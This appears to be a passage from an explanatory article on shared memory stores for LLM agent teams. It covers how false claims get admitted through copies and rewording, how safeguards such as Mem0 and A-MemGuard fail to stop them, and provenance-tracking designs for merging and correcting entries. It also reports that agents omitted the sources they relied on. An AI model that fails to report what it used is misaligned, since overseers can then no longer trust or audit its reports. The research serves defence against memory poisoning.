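| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Independent-source vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |

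The vote that required independent sources rejected 69% to 88% of false claims, but it also rejected 87% to 95% of true ones. In the 60 basic configurations for each model, it admitted nothing. Such a policy discards the evidence that a merge is supposed to combine. When the bridge copies find a memo, a lawsuit and a photograph, each finding has one source. All three would be rejected under this rule, and a reader would stay at the baseline of 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.923. One source is enough to store a finding, provided the entry names the source. Independence matters later, when a reader decides how strong the entries are as combined evidence.

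The vote also failed at its main job when a copy was reworded. It never admitted a false claim backed by a verbatim copy, but with reworded copies the three voting policies led to false final answers in 65% to 72% of configurations, because wording is a poor guide to where a report came from.

The source-type gate did best, with false answers in 6% to 9% of configurations, but it relies entirely on correct labels. The false-answer rate was zero when the reworded copy of a falsehood was labeled as web text, and 70% when it was labeled as a register document. With the gate, agents also gave no correct answers in one group of scenarios, where they had to combine a background fact with a later one, although they got 90% right in two other groups. An operator who uses such a gate should have software assign the label based on where it fetched the document, rather than accept a label that comes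 with the text.

Li, Wang and colleagues also gave one policy the true record of which document copied which. The policy rejected every copy, verbatim or reworded, but it admitted a false claim in 95% of configurations when an independent document repeated it. Knowing where documents come from prevents double counting, but two independent sources can both be wrong.

### What happens after a false claim gets in

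When the store held one false belief and no true one on the same question, the final reader repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases with every model. The prompt described the store as "a memory of vetted beliefs" and instructed the reader to use nothing else, so a reader following its instructions had no way to find the mistake. Still, the result shows that no later step will catch a false entry if readers see only the claim.

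Storing a true belief alongside the false one helped a lot. With one of each, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases. Counting cases where it gave both answers, the false one appeared in 60% of cases with Qwen but only 16% with Claude. All the evidence for this benefit comes from scenarios in which a later document confirmed the truth. The benefit also seemed to weaken as false entries accumulated. With three or more false entries and one true belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, though there were just 24 such cases.

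The researchers also tried two existing safeguards. Mem0, a widely used memory system, merges duplicates whenever an agent writes. With Llama it absorbed 86% of the entries the policy had admitted, yet 60% of configurations ended with a false belief in the store, compared with 63% without Mem0, because merging ten copies of a false claim leaves one copy in place. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited documents and with nearby beliefs, so a false claim that accurately reports a false document passes. It rejected no false claims from Qwen or Claude, 1% from Gemma and 18% from Llama.

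To measure how much of the harm came from write-back, the researchers reran the policy that admits everything but stopped the agents from reading the store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their earlier claims came from reading one another. But the number of false beliefs written fell only from 28 to 27, and with Qwen it stayed at 33. Write-back had increased agreement with falsehoods that were already in the documents, but had created few new ones.

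That result is reassuring only for a store that admits everything and a reader who gives a one-line answer. Extra agreement can't change the decision of a policy that already admits every entry. It could change the decision of a policy that counts support, but the researchers didn't test one. It also changes a reader's probability if the reader multiplies by a ratio for every entry, as in the memo example.

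Li, Wang and colleagues call their live results descriptive, and the invented scenarios don't show how often these failures happen in real use. Another part of the benchmark suggests that better policies are possible. It uses 400 test cases built from public fact-checking data and scores each policy on whether it chooses the action a fixed standard calls for. Two simple trained classifiers matched the standard about 65% of the time, while the best hand-written rule matched it 37% of the time and the language-model judges 41% to 48%. But the standard requires two independent sources, so a high score means agreement with that requirement and not necessarily a more accurate store.

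### Combining entries when a copy reads them

If the store admits single-source findings and their restatements, a copy reading from it has to work out which entries are redundant. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CAMA (Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration) that does this separately for each question. A permanent grouping wouldn't work, because two entries from one inspection report may be redundant for a question about the opening date but complementary for a question about cost.

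CAMA first retrieves ten entries. A trained network then assigns them to up to six groups, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. An entry can belong partly to several groups. Recorded links between entries make the network more likely to group linked entries together but don't guarantee it.

Next, CAMA calculates how many independent pieces of evidence the entries contain. The presence eⱼ of group j is the largest share that any single entry assigns to it. Using the maximum and not the sum means that a tenth restatement adds nothing. Dividing each presence by the total gives pⱼ, and with the settings Lin and colleagues use, the effective number is

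N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²).

Suppose the store returns three restatements of the memo and one entry about the site photograph, and the network separates the two sources perfectly. Both groups have a presence of 1, so p is 1/2 for each and N is 2. Seven more restatements of the memo would leave N at 2. If the network instead splits the photograph entry evenly between the two groups, the presences are 1 and 0.5, and N falls to 1.8.

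This number measures how many sources the entries cover and how evenly, unlike the effective number of reports, which is calculated from a correlation. It doesn't measure how strong any of them is, so a decisive memo and a trivial rumour would also give 2. It can mislead when the network's grouping of an entry is uncertain. A single entry spread evenly over all six groups gives each the same presence, so the formula returns 6. CAMA scores confidence in the grouping separately, but its fixed test for sufficient evidence uses only N and how concentrated the final probabilities are.

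To choose an answer, CAMA scores how strongly each entry supports each candidate and averages the scores within each group. It then weights each group's average by the group's presence and estimated reliability, and adds the results. This resembles averaging several readings of one memo and then multiplying the ratios of separate findings. The formula has no term for a baseline, so it can't replace the baseline-corrected product when an operator needs a probability.

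CAMA can take up to three extra steps before it answers. It can search again with a different query, in case the first search missed an independent source, or trace an entry back to its parent, the entry it came from. Tracing sometimes shows that two apparently separate entries have the same parent, which should lower N. A trained policy chooses whether to search, trace or stop, and it receives a reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for each step.

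Lin and colleagues tested the method on three memory benchmarks after adding paraphrases and summaries of existing entries to them. The table gives results on one of them, MemoryAgentBench, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Correct when copies of a wrong claim outnumber the right evidence | Answer changes when copies are added |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over entries | 33.5% | 44.8% |
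| Best competing method | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| CAMA without grouping | 48.2% | 32.7% |
| CAMA without recorded links as a guide | 63.4% | 13.8% |
| CAMA without tracing | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% |

Grouping matters most, but the recorded links and tracing each add several points. CAMA used 14,600 tokens per question, about half as many as the best competing method, though simple retrieval used 3,200. The researchers made the extra copies themselves and recorded where each came from, and the network trained on those links, so it may do worse in a store where agents left out the links or rewrote a claim several times.

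### Merging separate stores

Some copies keep their own stores and exchange entries later, and *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this. When a claim arrives from another store, the receiver inserts it as new, merges it with a matching claim, links it to a related one, records a conflict, or rejects it as out of date. The receiver decides based on whether the incoming claim and a stored one have the same key, how similar their text is, and whether a language model trained on logical inference finds that one implies or contradicts the other. It saves the decision and the tests behind it so that an operator can check any merge afterwards.

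On questions that require facts from several documents, the merged store found the needed facts about as reliably as one central store, and it used about 11% less storage than keeping everything. The protocol wrongly merged 1.3% of the candidate pairs that the researchers checked. In all 30 trials with real network splits, the stores came to agree again on the status of every claim. With a rule that keeps the latest write, they did so in only 11.

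MELD keeps contradictory claims without judging which is true. It also leaves for future work the use of overlapping evidence as a signal, which is what merging beliefs needs most. Whether two entries make the same claim is a separate question from whether they rest on the same evidence. If one store holds "the bridge will open late" because of the memo and another holds it because of the lawsuit, combining them into one claim saves space, but the combined entry has to keep both sources so that a reader doesn't count two findings as one.

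### Correcting the store

Agents need to correct the beliefs in a shared store as well as choose carefully which ones to admit. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents could in principle contest, demote or replace a belief in any round, but they never did so under any of the eight policies. All 1,695 false beliefs they admitted were still in the store at the end, and nearly every configuration that admitted a false belief admitted its first in round one or two.

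The experiment with six write-backs showed that adding a correction isn't enough if the old claim has descendants. Li, Yao and colleagues therefore propose selecting one entry per family of descendants, excluding families that a verified correction has replaced, and telling the model to prefer verified evidence. The old entries remain in storage for later checks. Across four memory systems, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

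Most of the gain depended on having a good correction. With only the selection and exclusion steps, DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7%, worse than with no treatment, because the model had lost the old answer without getting a new one. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The method also relied on family labels that the researchers supplied. Keeping only one entry per family is too strict for long documents, since two passages from one inspection report can each be useful.

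In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction should replace the earlier version without erasing it, because it is worth remembering that an entry was wrong. They also want a person or an explicit process to approve whatever becomes shared. In the one system they document, a memory file without such review held three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. Human approval is slow, so it makes most sense for the few entries that many copies will rely on.

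### A minimal entry

An entry needs five fields to support a correct merge:

- **Claim:** what the writer found, in a sentence or two, with a pointer to the original passage.
- **Likelihood:** how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. For a yes-or-no question, a likelihood ratio is enough.
- **Evidence roots:** the original documents or observations behind the claim, with a mark on those the writer opened itself.
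- **Parent entries:** the stored entries the writer had read.
- **Baseline version:** which merged belief the writer started from, with a list of the entries already included in it.

The model supplies the claim and the likelihood. Software should fill in the other three fields from its logs, because agents don't reliably report what they used. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, the prompt told agents to name any stored belief that a claim relied on, but Qwen's agents named none for any of their 78 claims in the basic configurations. The logs show which entries a copy read but not which ones influenced it, so the parent field should list every entry it read.

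The reader then counts a likelihood ratio only if the writer opened the root itself, and counts each root once. Here are four entries about the bridge, all from copies that started at version 1 of the baseline, which is 0.2.

| Entry | Writer | Claim | Likelihood ratio | Roots | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A memo reports a delay | 4 | Memo (opened) | None |
| 2 | B | The schedule has slipped | None | Memo | 1 |
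| 3 | C | A photograph shows unfinished work | 2 | Photograph (opened) | None |
| 4 | C | Several findings point to a late opening | None | Memo, photograph (opened) | 1, 2, 3 |

Entry 4 adds nothing to entry 3, because C opened only one root, the photograph, which entry 3 already covers. A reader who saw only the claims might treat entry 2 as another finding with a ratio of 4, and entry 4 as one with a ratio of 8. The odds would then be 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 64, or a probability of 0.985. A reader who also sees the other fields counts the memo and the photograph once each and gets odds of 0.25 × 4 × 2 = 2, or a probability of 0.667.

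The mark for opened roots also keeps restatements out of averages. Suppose another copy opens the memo without having seen the store and gives it a ratio of 9. The two real readings, A's 4 and this 9, have a geometric mean of 6. If two restatements of A's reading also entered the average at 4 each, the mean would fall to 4.9 just because copies had repeated A's reading.

Recording the baseline version in each entry prevents a similar error between rounds. Suppose the operator merges the four entries in the table and gets odds of 2, which become version 2 of the baseline. A new copy, D, starts from version 2, reads the contractor's lawsuit and reports odds of 12. Dividing 12 by the baseline odds of 2 gives the lawsuit's ratio of 6, so the merged odds are 2 × 6 = 12, or a probability of 0.923. If the entry didn't record the version, a reader might divide by the original 0.25 and so count the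 memo and the photograph twice.

The format can't show that entries share a source if nobody recorded that source, such as a press release behind two news articles. A reader who suspects a shared source can merge just those entries conservatively.

If the memo turns out to be a forgery, the operator adds a retraction that lists the memo as a root. Entry 1 then stops counting, and a search for the memo among the roots also finds entries 2 and 4, whose wording depends on it. Version 2 of the baseline also included the memo, so the operator goes back to version 1 and multiplies its odds by the factors for the remaining findings. The new odds are 0.25 × 2 × 6 = 3, or a probability of 0.75.
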